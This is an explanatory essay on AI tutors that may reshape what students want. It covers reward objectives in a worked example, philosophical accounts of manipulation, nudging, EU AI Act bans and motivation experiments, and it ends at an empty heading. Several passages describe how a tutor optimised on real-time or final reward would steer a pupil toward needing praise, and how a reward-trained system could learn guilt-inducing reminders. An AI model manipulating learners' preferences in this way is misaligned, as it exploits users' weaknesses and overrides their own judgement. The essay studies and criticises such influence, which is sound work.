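Natural-shift reward uses the ratings Mina would have given at each point if she had never had the tutor, which accounts for the ways people mature on their own. But Mina would have stayed in state 1, so the totals match those for initial reward. A tutor following this rule would not aim to help her want anything she would not have come to want anyway.

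Constrained real-time reward strictly bans influence on what the learner wants, so a tutor that followed it would hardly be able to teach. It permits answers here only because they don't change what she wants.

Real-time reward scores each session by what Mina wants during it. This seems fair, since she is the one being taught. Over one session, the tutor would give answers. Over two, it would choose praise, which scores 4 + 10 = 14, while answers score 10 and guided work scores 1 + 8 = 9. The tutor gives up one point in the first session to change what she wants, then scores five points more in every later session than it would by giving answers. The long-horizon result uses the same arithmetic, although Mina has three possible states and can move back.

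Final reward scores the whole course by Mina's judgment at the end. People often judge better in hindsight, but this method leaves out her judgment in September. Praise therefore wins even over a single session, scoring 10 against 8 for guided work and 5 for answers.

Under privileged reward, the developers pick one state of mind as the right judge. The tutor gives answers if they pick state 1, guided work if they pick state 2, and praise if they pick state 3, so their choice determines the result.

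Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. It requires a policy to score at least as well as having no system, from every state the person can reach. Ten sessions of praise score −30 from state 2, against 0 for no tutor, so the rule forbids them. Answers score 50, 20 and 10 from the three states, and guided work scores 10, 80 and 0, so both pass.

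Mixtures also pass if state 2's total is at least zero. The condition is 2a + 8g − 3p ≥ 0, where a, g and p are the numbers of sessions spent on answers, guided work and praise. Six sessions of answers and four of praise just pass, at 12 − 12 = 0. Three of guided work and seven of praise pass at 24 − 21 = 3. A parent told that every possible Mina would prefer this last tutor to none might not guess that seven of its ten sessions went to praise and streaks.

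The "Pareto" part of the rule then removes any policy if another permitted policy is rated higher from some state and no lower from any other. Here it removes only schedules that leave a session empty. Every kind of session with the tutor has the same weighted sum, 345, when the ratings from the three states are multiplied by 49, 37 and 26. So if one full schedule is rated higher than another from one state, it must be rated lower from a different state, and the rule gives no basis for choosing which of them Mina should get.

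### Who speaks for Mina

Pettigrew's averages don't settle her case either. If we use the ratings as his values, and give Mina's future self a weight of w and her present self 1 − w, answers score 5, praise scores 4 + 6w, and guided work scores 1 + 7w. Praise scores higher than answers once w is above 1/6, and guided work never scores higher than praise. Guided work can win only if Mina gives more weight to the future self who wants to understand than to the one who wants praise. She may well do so if someone asks her, but then she has chosen the standard herself before calculating any averages.

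The model does not represent such a choice directly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people's views about influence enter it only through their ratings of what the system does. Mina's rating of 4 for praise reflects how pleasant a session of praise is, not whether she wants to become someone who needs it. Suppose she would object to that in states 1 and 2, and the developers enter her objection as an extra −20 in the session that moves her to state 3. Under real-time reward, the system then chooses guided work for courses of three to nine sessions, but praise again for courses of ten or more. Enough later praise can outweigh her objection if it counts as just one more number, so it protects her reliably only if the developers treat it as a veto.

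If Mina in state 2 rated guided work 12 rather than 8, real-time reward would favor it for any course of three sessions or more. But that result would reflect her greater enthusiasm in that state, and a designer could reverse it by making the praise more appealing. Adding up ratings also assumes that a 10 from Mina when she wants praise measures the same thing as an 8 from Mina when she wants to understand. ParetoUD avoids that assumption by comparing ratings only within each state, which is also why it can't choose between answers and guided work.

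Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A good teacher does this with thirty pupils a day. But a tutor's developers have to put a standard into its reward, and someone with the authority to choose that standard has to do it.

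Training on whatever ratings come in is also a choice. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks in effect use real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. They liken the usual training of language models on human ratings to final reward or to myopic reward, depending on how one describes the training. With Mina's numbers, real-time and final reward lead to praise and myopic reward leads to answers, though only experiments can show whether real systems behave this way. A company that wanted her to have guided work would have to favor preferences she does not have yet, and explain to her why her current rating of 5 for answers counted for less.

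## What makes an influence on a student manipulative

If the company explained to Mina why her rating counted for less, it would be giving her reasons, which nobody would call manipulation. If her school ordered her to do the guided sessions, that would be compulsion. Manipulation lies between the two. Supporters of all four views would agree that a tutor should not manipulate its pupils, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether ordinary teaching counts as manipulation depends on which definition is used.

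### Six ways to influence a pupil

The oldest of six test cases comes from *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau's book about the upbringing of an imaginary boy. Rousseau advised tutors to let a pupil think he is always in charge while they keep the real control. In one episode, Emile asks what use there is in knowing where the sun stands, and his tutor drops the lesson. The next morning the tutor takes him for a walk in the forest north of Montmorency and pretends to be lost. Emile is soon hungry and in tears. The tutor asks questions that help him work out from the noon shadows which way is south. Emile then finds the town just behind the trees and decides that astronomy is useful after all.

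The other five are more familiar. A chemistry teacher loves her subject, and by spring her enthusiasm has spread to half the class. A primary school gives each child a small prize, such as a bookmark, for every five books read. Mina's app counts the days she has logged in. A tutor notices that a boy follows football and gives him percentage problems about league tables and ticket prices. Another tutor writes "Great effort!" under every piece of work, including a paragraph that took two minutes.

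We need experiments to find out whether prizes or football problems make pupils keener, but the definitions of manipulation can help us judge whether these methods would be acceptable if they worked.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or one specific to her, such as a fear or money trouble.

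They count an influence as manipulative only if it is hidden, mainly because people can usually allow for influences they know about. A boy who knows that his friend is trying to talk him into joining the chess club can weigh the friend's motives along with the arguments. If the influence is hidden, he can't do this, and he feels tricked when he finds out. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, though persuasion is far more acceptable.

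Some manipulation is obvious to the person being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends the weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing.

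Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly play on guilt have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. Their definition counts this as only attempted manipulation. Klenk replies that whether someone manipulates should depend on what he does, not on how alert his victim is. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and she happens to see through it, it would be odd for her luck to change what he did. Klenk also worries that if awareness makes manipulation disappear, a government may prefer to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. A school that reasoned this way could teach Mina how streaks work instead of removing the streak.

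Mina's case is also a problem for the hidden-influence view because she knows about the counter and it works on her anyway. Ashton and Franklin side with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who deny that manipulation must be hidden. A person can know that someone is manipulating her, and how, and still give way. Dropping "covertly" from the definition leaves the exploiting of a weakness. Ashton and Franklin add that manipulation happens without the target's permission, which explains why the woman who set up a streak to get herself to practise her scales was not manipulated.

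### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In 1996 the American philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an account of manipulation based on the result the manipulator wants. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make hers fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if a person dwells on something that matters little to her decision. Iago manipulates Othello because he makes him jealous when Desdemona has done nothing to justify it.

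This account suits teaching because it doesn't treat emotional influence as suspect in itself. A history teacher who makes her class angry about children working in Victorian mines is not manipulating them, since anger is a fitting response to the facts. She would be manipulating them if she invented a massacre to make them angrier.

Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards count. Noggle judged an influence by the influencer's own standards, while others use an objective standard. The difference matters if a company's designers sincerely believe that a broken streak is worth dreading. Teaching Mina to dread one is then not manipulative by their standards, but it is by an objective standard, because all she would lose is a number.

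An objective standard for desires is hard to find, though. It is easy to show that a belief is false, but Peters could not show that preferring bingo to poetry is a mistake. Noggle's account therefore works better for a tutor that misleads pupils than for one that gives them an odd but harmless taste.

Pressure is also a problem for the view that manipulation works by causing mistakes, because a teenager who nags her parents for a phone doesn't give them any false belief. In 2025 Noggle answered that manipulative pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. This describes Mina well on the nights when she thinks she ought to be asleep but does two easy problems at ten to midnight. It seems less true of the parents, who may sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether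 Noggle's answer will convince people.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition looks at what the influencer cares about when choosing a method. He holds that M, the manipulator, aims to manipulate a person S if and only if both of these are true:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something, by means of some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

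The reasons may well exist, and M may know them. A father who wants his small daughter to wear a coat knows that it is cold, but he may tell her that it makes her look like a princess because that gets the coat on faster. By Klenk's definition, he is manipulating her. Klenk accepts this, and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible with young children. He uses the word to describe a kind of influence, without implying that the influence is wrong.

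He first called this influence "careless". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped the word because it made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan carefully. He now calls his account the indifference view.

The definition covers Janice's father as well as the hidden cases, and it doesn't require a theory of which desires are faulty. But it is so broad that a teacher who dims the lights to calm a noisy class probably counts as manipulating the students. A parent who complained that a tutor was manipulative, in Klenk's sense, would still have to explain why that was bad. The definition may also exclude someone who lies in order to reveal a reason, which is roughly what Emile's tutor did.

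### Four tests for indoctrination

Philosophers of education have argued since the 1960s over the similar question of when teaching becomes indoctrination, mostly with religion and politics in mind. They proposed four tests.

Some judged indoctrination by the teacher's method. On their view, teachers indoctrinate when they instil a belief through repetition, charm or silencing objections rather than by giving reasons. But if Peters was right that small children need training before they can follow reasons, this test would count all parents as indoctrinators.

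Others, including the British philosopher Antony Flew, looked at content. Flew thought that only doctrines could be indoctrinated, meaning beliefs that are false or not known to be true. Yet a biology teacher could drill a class in evolution until the students recited it perfectly and treated every question about it as an insult. Their education would have gone wrong even though the theory is true.

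The New Zealand philosopher Ivan Snook proposed that a teacher indoctrinates if he intends his pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. This definition applies to the biology teacher, but it misses a sincere teacher who grew up in a closed community and passes on his closed-mindedness while believing he is teaching his pupils to think.

The remaining test is the outcome, meaning whether pupils end up closed to reasons against the belief or value. This comes closest to what people fear from indoctrination. But the test is hard to use in time, because nobody can apply it until the pupils have met a good objection. It can also be unfair to a teacher whose pupil became dogmatic despite her efforts. Method and intention are better treated as warning signs that this outcome may follow.

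Unlike indoctrination, which has to last, manipulation can be over in an evening. Mina's streak may be manipulative without being a form of indoctrination, since she might readily agree that the Saturday sessions are a waste of time.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each criterion to the six cases. "Yes" means the case meets the criterion. I have extended the indoctrination tests from beliefs to wants.

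| Criterion | Emile's tutor | Enthusiasm | Reading prizes | Streak | Football problems | Praise for any work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, and exploits a weakness (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Exploits a weakness, hidden or not | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifferent to revealing reasons (Klenk) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the motive | Yes |
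| Indoctrination: method | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indoctrination: content | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Indoctrination: intention | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indoctrination: outcome | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Praise given whatever the quality of the work is the most manipulative of these influences, though some people think of it as kindness. It plays on a student's wish for approval. A student told "Great effort!" wrongly believes that the tutor has judged his paragraph, and he can't easily discover that he would have got the same praise for any other. The tutor could avoid this by praising only what is good in the work, such as a well-chosen verb.

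People disagree about whether the streak is manipulative only if they disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Mina can see the counter, but she may not know that the company kept it because pupils who had one came back more often. On the hidden-influence view, the company could stop manipulating her by adding a notice that people hate to lose a streak. The notice would be an improvement, but she would probably still log in at ten to midnight, so Benn and Lazar's position fits her case better.

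Emile's tutor is the most interesting case because he counts as manipulative under the other accounts of manipulation but not under Klenk's definition. The tutor lied about being lost and let a hungry child cry. But he chose this trick because it would show Emile a real reason to care about the sun's position, and Emile can check that reason on any sunny day. Both verdicts seem partly right, since the tutor wronged Emile by deceiving him but left him with a want he has good reason to have. Much of the deceit was unnecessary. The tutor could have said, "Let's find our way home without asking anyone," and Emile would have had the same puzzle and could have said no.

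Prizes get the opposite result, with only Klenk's definition and the method test counting against them, because a bookmark doesn't show a child why books are worth reading. A teacher may answer that the books will do that once the children open them. This defence is fair if she watches whether it happens and stops the prizes when it doesn't, but poor if all she wants is a higher number of books borrowed. The football problems raise the same question about motive, because a designer may have chosen them to show the boy what percentages are for or only to keep him at the screen.

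Infectious enthusiasm fails only the method test, which is a reason to doubt the test. The chemistry teacher's delight draws attention to something the pupils can then see for themselves, even though it isn't an argument. Faked delight would be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion in a democracy, which rule out appealing to emotions the speaker does not share. A language model that writes "I love this problem!" would have trouble meeting these conditions, because nobody can check whether it loves anything.

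No definition handles all six cases well, and some philosophers doubt that one is needed. The same encyclopedia entry reports Anne Barnhill's view that, for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. Someone judging a tutor could follow her advice by asking whether each device works by exploiting a weakness, and whether the designers would have kept it even if it showed pupils no reason.

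### Nudging in schools

Schools nudge pupils as well as teach them. A canteen may put the fruit at eye level, and a school may enter pupils for advanced maths unless they opt out. Both nudges leave every option open, but people disagree about whether they are a fair way to treat someone who is there to learn.

A school can't avoid influencing students' choices because, as defenders of nudges point out, something has to be at eye level and some option has to be the default. But that doesn't excuse every influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train where passengers are bound to bump into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Jones can't defend this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

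Susser and colleagues judge nudges case by case. They don't think a nutrition label is manipulative, because it helps people notice and consider something. They find placing fruit at eye level in a canteen plausibly manipulative, since it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias, though its benefits may still justify it. In a tutor, a chart of which topics a pupil has mastered resembles the label. A menu that hides the "finish for today" button at the bottom has the same fault as the fruit placement, but lacks the benefits that might justify it.

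Schools have an argument for nudging that governments lack, because they may already compel children to do many things, and a nudge is gentler than a rule. But schools are also supposed to teach children to choose well, which gives them a special reason for caution. A girl who takes an apple because it was nearest eats better that day but learns nothing about food, so she may choose differently if the shelves change next year.

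The best school nudges therefore lead to something that teaches, and still work when the pupils know about them. A tutor that opens in guided mode can meet both conditions. It can tell Mina why it starts there and let her switch, and if she stays she practises algebra. Entering her for advanced maths by default is harder to judge, since she may end up taking it for two years without having thought about it. Even if the course opened up careers and she was later grateful, it would have been better to tell her what it offered and ask whether she wanted to take it.

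### What an AI tutor changes

A human teacher influences pupils mostly in front of other people. If she praised every piece of work, the class would soon notice and laugh about it, and a colleague might raise it with her. Mina's conversations with her AI tutor are private. She can't compare the praise she gets with what the girl at the next desk gets, and neither can her mother unless someone shows her the record.

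The tutor can also tailor its influence to an individual pupil. Susser and colleagues describe digital platforms as settings that adjust to each user in real time and keep learning about them. They cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or like "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A tutor needs similar information so that it can give a tired, discouraged pupil an easier problem, but it could also use that information to tell when she is least able to resist a compliment.

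Software can test ways of influencing students far faster than a teacher can. Suppose an app tries ten reminders on different pupils and keeps the one that brings the most back, "Your tutor misses you." That reminder may raise the share who return from only 40% to 42%, so it makes no difference to most of the children who see it. But among five million pupils, it brings back 100,000 who would have done something else that evening.

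A language model wrote the ten reminders and a program picked the winner by counting, so it is hard to say who intended this. No one at the company decided to make children feel guilty. The blog post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues from cases like this that manipulation should be defined without intention, because algorithms don't seem to have intentions and their makers may not have manipulative ones.

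Others keep intention but define it by behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) draws on an account in which a system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise when the outcome happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it. A tutor trained with return visits as its reward could meet all four conditions. It could have sent a different reminder, it logs who comes back, it has learned which wording brings students back, and each return raises its reward. A program that simply counted returns and kept the reminder with the most would fit less well, because it predicts very little.

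Klenk's approach avoids some of this difficulty. If the reward depends only on return visits, nothing in the training favours reminders that give pupils a good reason to return, and the system is indifferent in his sense whether or not it has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the view that an algorithm manipulates when its designers took too little care to prevent it, which traces the fault to people. This may be the most useful answer for a school, since it can ask the company what it tested, what it kept and why, but can't question a program about its motives.

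### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some of these influences. Three of the bans matter for tutors, and all three have applied since February 2025.

One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another ban covers systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not deception or an impaired decision. The third ban covers AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions,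 except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act's requirement of significant harm probably exempts most streaks. Two easy problems on a Saturday do Mina little harm, but months of lost sleep might count as significant. Her age would help her case, because research cited by Kanwal and Tran found that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and peer influence. The company could not defend itself merely by showing that it meant no harm, because intent to cause harm is unnecessary under the Act's preamble.

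In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the bans. One of their examples of exploiting children's age is a game that uses AI to give each child personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. A tutor that timed its praise in this way would risk breaking the ban. A simple day counter that works the same way for everyone is much further from that example.

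The guidelines limit the ban on inferring emotions to systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. A school may not use a camera system to gauge how interested its pupils are, but a tutor may infer from the words Mina types that she is fed up, since the content of a message is not biometric data. The ban therefore doesn't cover the main source of information that a tutor built on a language model has about her mood.

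These bans were still in place in December 2026, although the EU had changed other parts of the Act during the year. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems include those that assess what students have learned and use the result to steer their learning, as many AI tutors in schools do. Their makers therefore have another year before they must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. The newest ban, which the European Commission announced on 2 December in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), concerns sexual images, not tutoring. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking it at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets the same maximum for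 the older bans.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman criticised the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the Act for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. The final text still refers to behaviour. They worried that an AI system could change what someone wants without affecting what she does until much later, when nobody would connect the two. A tutor might teach a 12-year-old boy to dislike any problem he can't solve at once. He would keep doing his homework, but at 16 he would drop maths and physics. They proposed that the Act also forbid AI systems from purposefully and materially manipulating or distorting preferences.

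The gap is real, but it would be hard to close without also restricting good teaching. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman count automatic likings as preferences too, and a good chemistry course deliberately changes many of those. A court that applied their rule would have to decide which changes were distortions, and it would face the same disagreements philosophers do. The law avoids most of these disagreements by focusing on behaviour and significant harm, but as a result it does not cover the boy who gave up physics.

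## What experiments show about changing students' wants

Mina and the boy who gave up physics are invented cases. Only experiments can show whether teachers and software change what students want, and for how long.

If a company reports that students liked maths more after a term with its tutor, a school should first ask how the company measured liking. A student may say on a questionnaire that she likes maths, pick up a maths puzzle when she could be doing something else, or choose more maths courses two years later, and she may do one of these without the others. The school should also ask when the company measured it, since a new program is often fun for a few weeks. And it should ask about similar students who did not use the tutor, because some of them will also have come to like maths more that term.

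### Momentary and lasting interest

In 2006 the psychologists Suzanne Hidi and K. Ann Renninger described four phases in the growth of an interest. Kulkarni and Chu (2026), in *Designing AI Tutors for Interest-Based Learning*, list them as triggered situational, maintained situational, emerging individual and well-developed individual interest. The person's surroundings mostly prompt and sustain the interest in the first two phases, and the person increasingly sustains it herself in the last two.

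Joe, the 12-year-old who has to take Latin, could go through all four. His teacher shows the class the graffiti from Pompeii, and he looks up from his desk (triggered). She builds three weeks of lessons around the town, and he pays attention throughout (maintained). Then he starts asking questions she hadn't planned for and looks up an inscription at home (emerging). At 16 he chooses Latin when he could have dropped it, keeps at it through the difficult authors, and can explain what he gets from it (well-developed). By then he probably values Latin as well as liking it.

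An interest can stall or fade at any phase, and most things that catch a child's attention lose it within days. A questionnaire at the end of a good lesson can't distinguish a boy who will choose Latin at 16 from one who just enjoyed the rude graffiti. Researchers have to check again later, preferably after the teacher has stopped using graffiti to hold the class's attention.

### Rewards and children's drawing

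The best-known experiment in this field made some children want to draw less. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett worked with 51 children at Stanford University's nursery school, all of whom liked drawing with felt-tip pens. A researcher took each child aside to draw for a few minutes. Some children agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest got none.

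One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out during free play, and hidden observers timed how long each child drew. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who got no certificate and 18.1% for those who got a surprise certificate. Lepper and his colleagues thought that a child who draws to win something may come to see drawing as just a way to win things. The surprise certificate couldn't have this effect, since the child had already finished drawing.

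This is strong evidence for a short-term effect, because the children were randomly assigned to treatments and the outcome was what they freely chose to do. But it covers only a couple of weeks and a single activity.

Psychologists then argued for decades about how general the result was. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments. When people expected a tangible reward, such as money or a prize, they later spent less of their free time on the activity, and the effect was larger in children than in college students. Unexpected rewards made no clear difference. Praise increased the time college students chose to spend on the activity, but for children the increase was too small to rule out chance. Other reviewers, including Judy Cameron and David Pierce, concluded that rewards did much less harm. The two groups disagree less about dull tasks, where rewards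 do little damage because people have little interest to lose.

The drawing experiment gives little reason to think the day counter in Mina's app spoiled an interest in maths, because she had none when the counting began. The risk is greater for a classmate who already did puzzles for fun and now does them to keep a streak going. Similarly, a teacher who gives out bookmarks for reading might do best to give them only to children who wouldn't read otherwise.

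### Lessons in patience

In a much larger trial, reported in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, Alan and Ertac (2017) tested a course meant to make students more willing to wait for a bigger reward instead of taking a smaller one now, a preference that affects much of what students do. The trial covered third- and fourth-graders in 37 state primary schools in Istanbul. The researchers randomly assigned 15 schools to teach the course in spring 2013 and 10 to teach it that autumn. Pupils in the other 12 never took it.

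Teachers gave the lessons for at least two hours a week over eight weeks. In the first lesson, the class read about Zeynep, a girl who wants a bicycle but keeps seeing things she would like to buy today. She uses a time machine to visit one future in which she saved and another in which she didn't. The pupils discussed how she would feel in each, then built a time machine of their own. They were not told to be patient. One story was about twin sisters with different tastes, and the class discussed how one of them might choose not to wait and never regret it.

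To measure patience, researchers brought toys and stationery into the classrooms and let the children make choices that determined what they received. In the first task, each child chose between two gifts that day and a larger number in a week. In later tasks, each child divided five tokens between that day and the next week, with interest on the tokens saved. The teachers were out of the room, and the assistants running the tasks did not know which schools had taught the course.

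| Time since the lessons | What the researchers measured | Pupils without the lessons | Pupils with the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | Gifts a child asked for in return for waiting a week | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Up to 8 months | Tokens spent today, out of five | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 to 12 months | Tokens spent today, with anonymous choices | 2.2 | 1.5 to 1.6 |

Soon after the lessons, the gap was a little under 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals differ), so the average child who had taken the course was more patient than roughly 61% of those who hadn't. This is a modest effect on any one child, but it hardly shrank over the first year.

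Almost three years after the first lessons, Alan and Ertac traced 63% of the children to their middle schools. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Teaching Patience in Classrooms for Improved Student Decision-Making and Behavior in Turkey*, that the effect lasted only for girls, for pupils who did well at school, and for those whose choices had been consistent from the start. J-PAL suggests that weaker pupils may need a longer or more intensive course.

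The lessons also seem to have affected behaviour outside the tasks. About 23% of pupils who did not take the course got a low grade for conduct, and the share was about ten percentage points lower among those who did. This result is weaker than it looks, because the teachers who gave the grades knew whether they had taught the course. In *Does a Forward-Looking Perspective Affect Self-Control and the Demand for Commitment?*, Alan, Ertac and Gumus (2020) provide better evidence. They gave children chocolate to divide between an earlier and a later date. Children who had taken lessons in looking ahead planned to eat less of it early than other children did, and then ate even less than they had planned.

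Alan and Ertac consider three explanations for what changed. A child may now care more about next week than she used to. She may instead care as much as before but picture next week better, in which case the lessons taught her a better way to get what she already wanted. Or the course may have made her want to be a patient person, so that waiting became pleasant in itself. All three explanations predict the same choices, so the measurements can't distinguish between them.

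*Children's patience and school track choices several years later* (2023) reports that, among 493 primary-school children, the more patient ones were more likely to choose an academic track at least three years later. The study doesn't show whether teaching patience changes what pupils go on to study, because nobody had taught these children to be patient. Something else about them or their families may explain both their patience and their choice of track.

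### A new politics textbook

China's government rewrote its high-school politics textbooks with the stated aim of shaping pupils' outlook. It introduced the new books in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. In each province, the first pupils to get the new books studied them throughout their three years of high school, while those one year ahead kept the old ones. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used this timing to estimate the books' effect. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had left school one to four years earlier.

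Students who had used the new books might differ from the others simply because they were younger or came from richer provinces. So Cantoni and colleagues modelled each attitude as a sum:

attitude = year-group effect + province effect + β × (1 for the new books, 0 for the old) + individual differences

β is the change in attitudes that remains after subtracting the usual differences between year groups and between provinces. It is positive if attitudes shifted further in the government's direction when a province switched books than they did between the same year groups elsewhere.

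Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were typically 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. The students' trust in banks, charities and people in general had not changed, which suggests that the books' content caused the shifts. The shifts were about as large in older students as in those who had just left school.

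The new books failed to make students keener on protecting the environment, and if anything made them slightly less keen. The evidence on behaviour is also mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but they were not measurably more active in politics.

Students might have written what they thought was acceptable. However, Cantoni and colleagues avoided questions that looked like exam questions, and the answers varied widely, with many students rating official bodies poorly. The sample is a larger worry, because only 18.6% of those invited took part, all of them at one elite university. Trust in officials is also closer to a belief than to a want. Still, the study is good evidence that ordinary schoolwork can shift attitudes for years, even when students know that the government chose the content.

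### Writing about why a subject matters

A cheaper method asks students to find their own reasons to care. In 2009 Chris Hulleman and Judith Harackiewicz reported an experiment with 262 American high-school science students. Every few weeks, the students wrote either about how the material related to their own lives or a summary of it, depending on which group they had been randomly assigned to. Among students who had expected to do badly, those who wrote about their lives reported more interest in science at the end of the semester and earned grades nearly two-thirds of a letter grade higher. The exercise made little difference to students who had expected to do well.

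It seems to matter who supplies the reasons for learning something. In laboratory experiments published in 2015, Elizabeth Canning and Harackiewicz taught students a technique for mental arithmetic. Telling students that the technique would be useful lowered the interest of those who lacked confidence, but asking them to think of uses for it helped these students. A tutor that tells Mina algebra will help her career may therefore do worse than one that asks her where she might use it.

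A much larger German trial, reported by Hanna Gaspard and colleagues in 2015, complicates this. It involved 1,916 ninth-graders in 82 maths classes. Some classes had a single 90-minute session on the relevance of maths, in which students either wrote about its relevance to them or discussed quotations from other young people about using it. Five months later, both groups still rated maths as more useful than classes without a session did, but only those who had discussed the quotations also said they enjoyed it more. Perhaps ninth-graders find it hard to think of uses for maths until they have heard some examples. The trial lasted longer than the American one, though it too relied on what students said about themselves.

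Harackiewicz and colleagues went on to measure the courses students took. In an experiment with 188 American families, published in 2012, they sent some parents of teenagers two brochures and a link to a website about the uses of maths and science, and sent the others nothing. Over their last two years of high school, the teenagers whose parents got the material took nearly one semester more of maths and science than the rest. In a later analysis, the brochures worked best for high-achieving girls and low-achieving boys, and did not help low-achieving girls.

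Few studies in this area have an outcome as solid as the number of courses students take. But that number doesn't show whether students wanted to take them. A girl may take an extra physics course because her mother insisted.

### Tutoring software before language models

After the drawing experiment, Lepper studied how good teachers make children want to work. He and his colleagues recorded expert human tutors with primary-school pupils who were struggling with maths. The tutors gave as much attention to a child's mood as to her arithmetic. They seldom told her that an answer was wrong, and instead asked a question that led her to notice the mistake. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) lists some of their other techniques, such as letting the pupil decide when to get help, pointing out what she got partly right, and stressing that a problem is hard. A child who hears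 that a problem is hard needn't feel stupid if she fails, and can be proud if she succeeds.

Lepper and Henderlong (2000) name four sources of the motivation to do something for its own sake: challenge, curiosity, control and context. Designers of tutoring software have borrowed these ideas, but the recordings of tutors working with children showed only what the tutors did and how the children responded at the time, and nobody checked whether the children did more maths at home the following month.

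Ivon Arroyo and Beverly Woolf, computer scientists in Massachusetts, added "learning companions" to a maths tutor. The companions, Jane and Jake, were animated characters of about the students' own age who reacted to students' progress and told them that effort improves ability. In a randomised trial with about a hundred students at two high schools, low-achieving students who worked with a companion reported less frustration and anxiety afterwards. In related studies, girls benefited more clearly than boys. These results concern feelings about the work during a few lessons, and don't show that students wanted to do more maths.

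The most lasting change came from software with a narrower aim. Ido Roll, Vincent Aleven and their colleagues worked with a commercial geometry tutor that gave hints in a series, the last of which nearly gave away the answer. Many students clicked through to it without reading the others. The researchers added the Help Tutor, a program that commented on how students used the hints. It might tell a student who was rushing to slow down and read, or suggest a hint to one who kept guessing. In a study of 67 students published in 2011, they combined it with short lessons on seeking help. In the month after this support ended, the students who had received it still used hints better than the comparison group, and did so on new topics.

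Here the researchers recorded what students did after the influence had stopped and compared it with what similar students did on the same software. However, the students did not learn more geometry. Better use of hints may also be a skill rather than a want, since a student can know how to use a hint well and still wish for the answer. But it is close to the habit a tutor might try to give Mina, who could always ask for the solution, and it lasted at least a few weeks without reminders.

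### AI tutors since 2025

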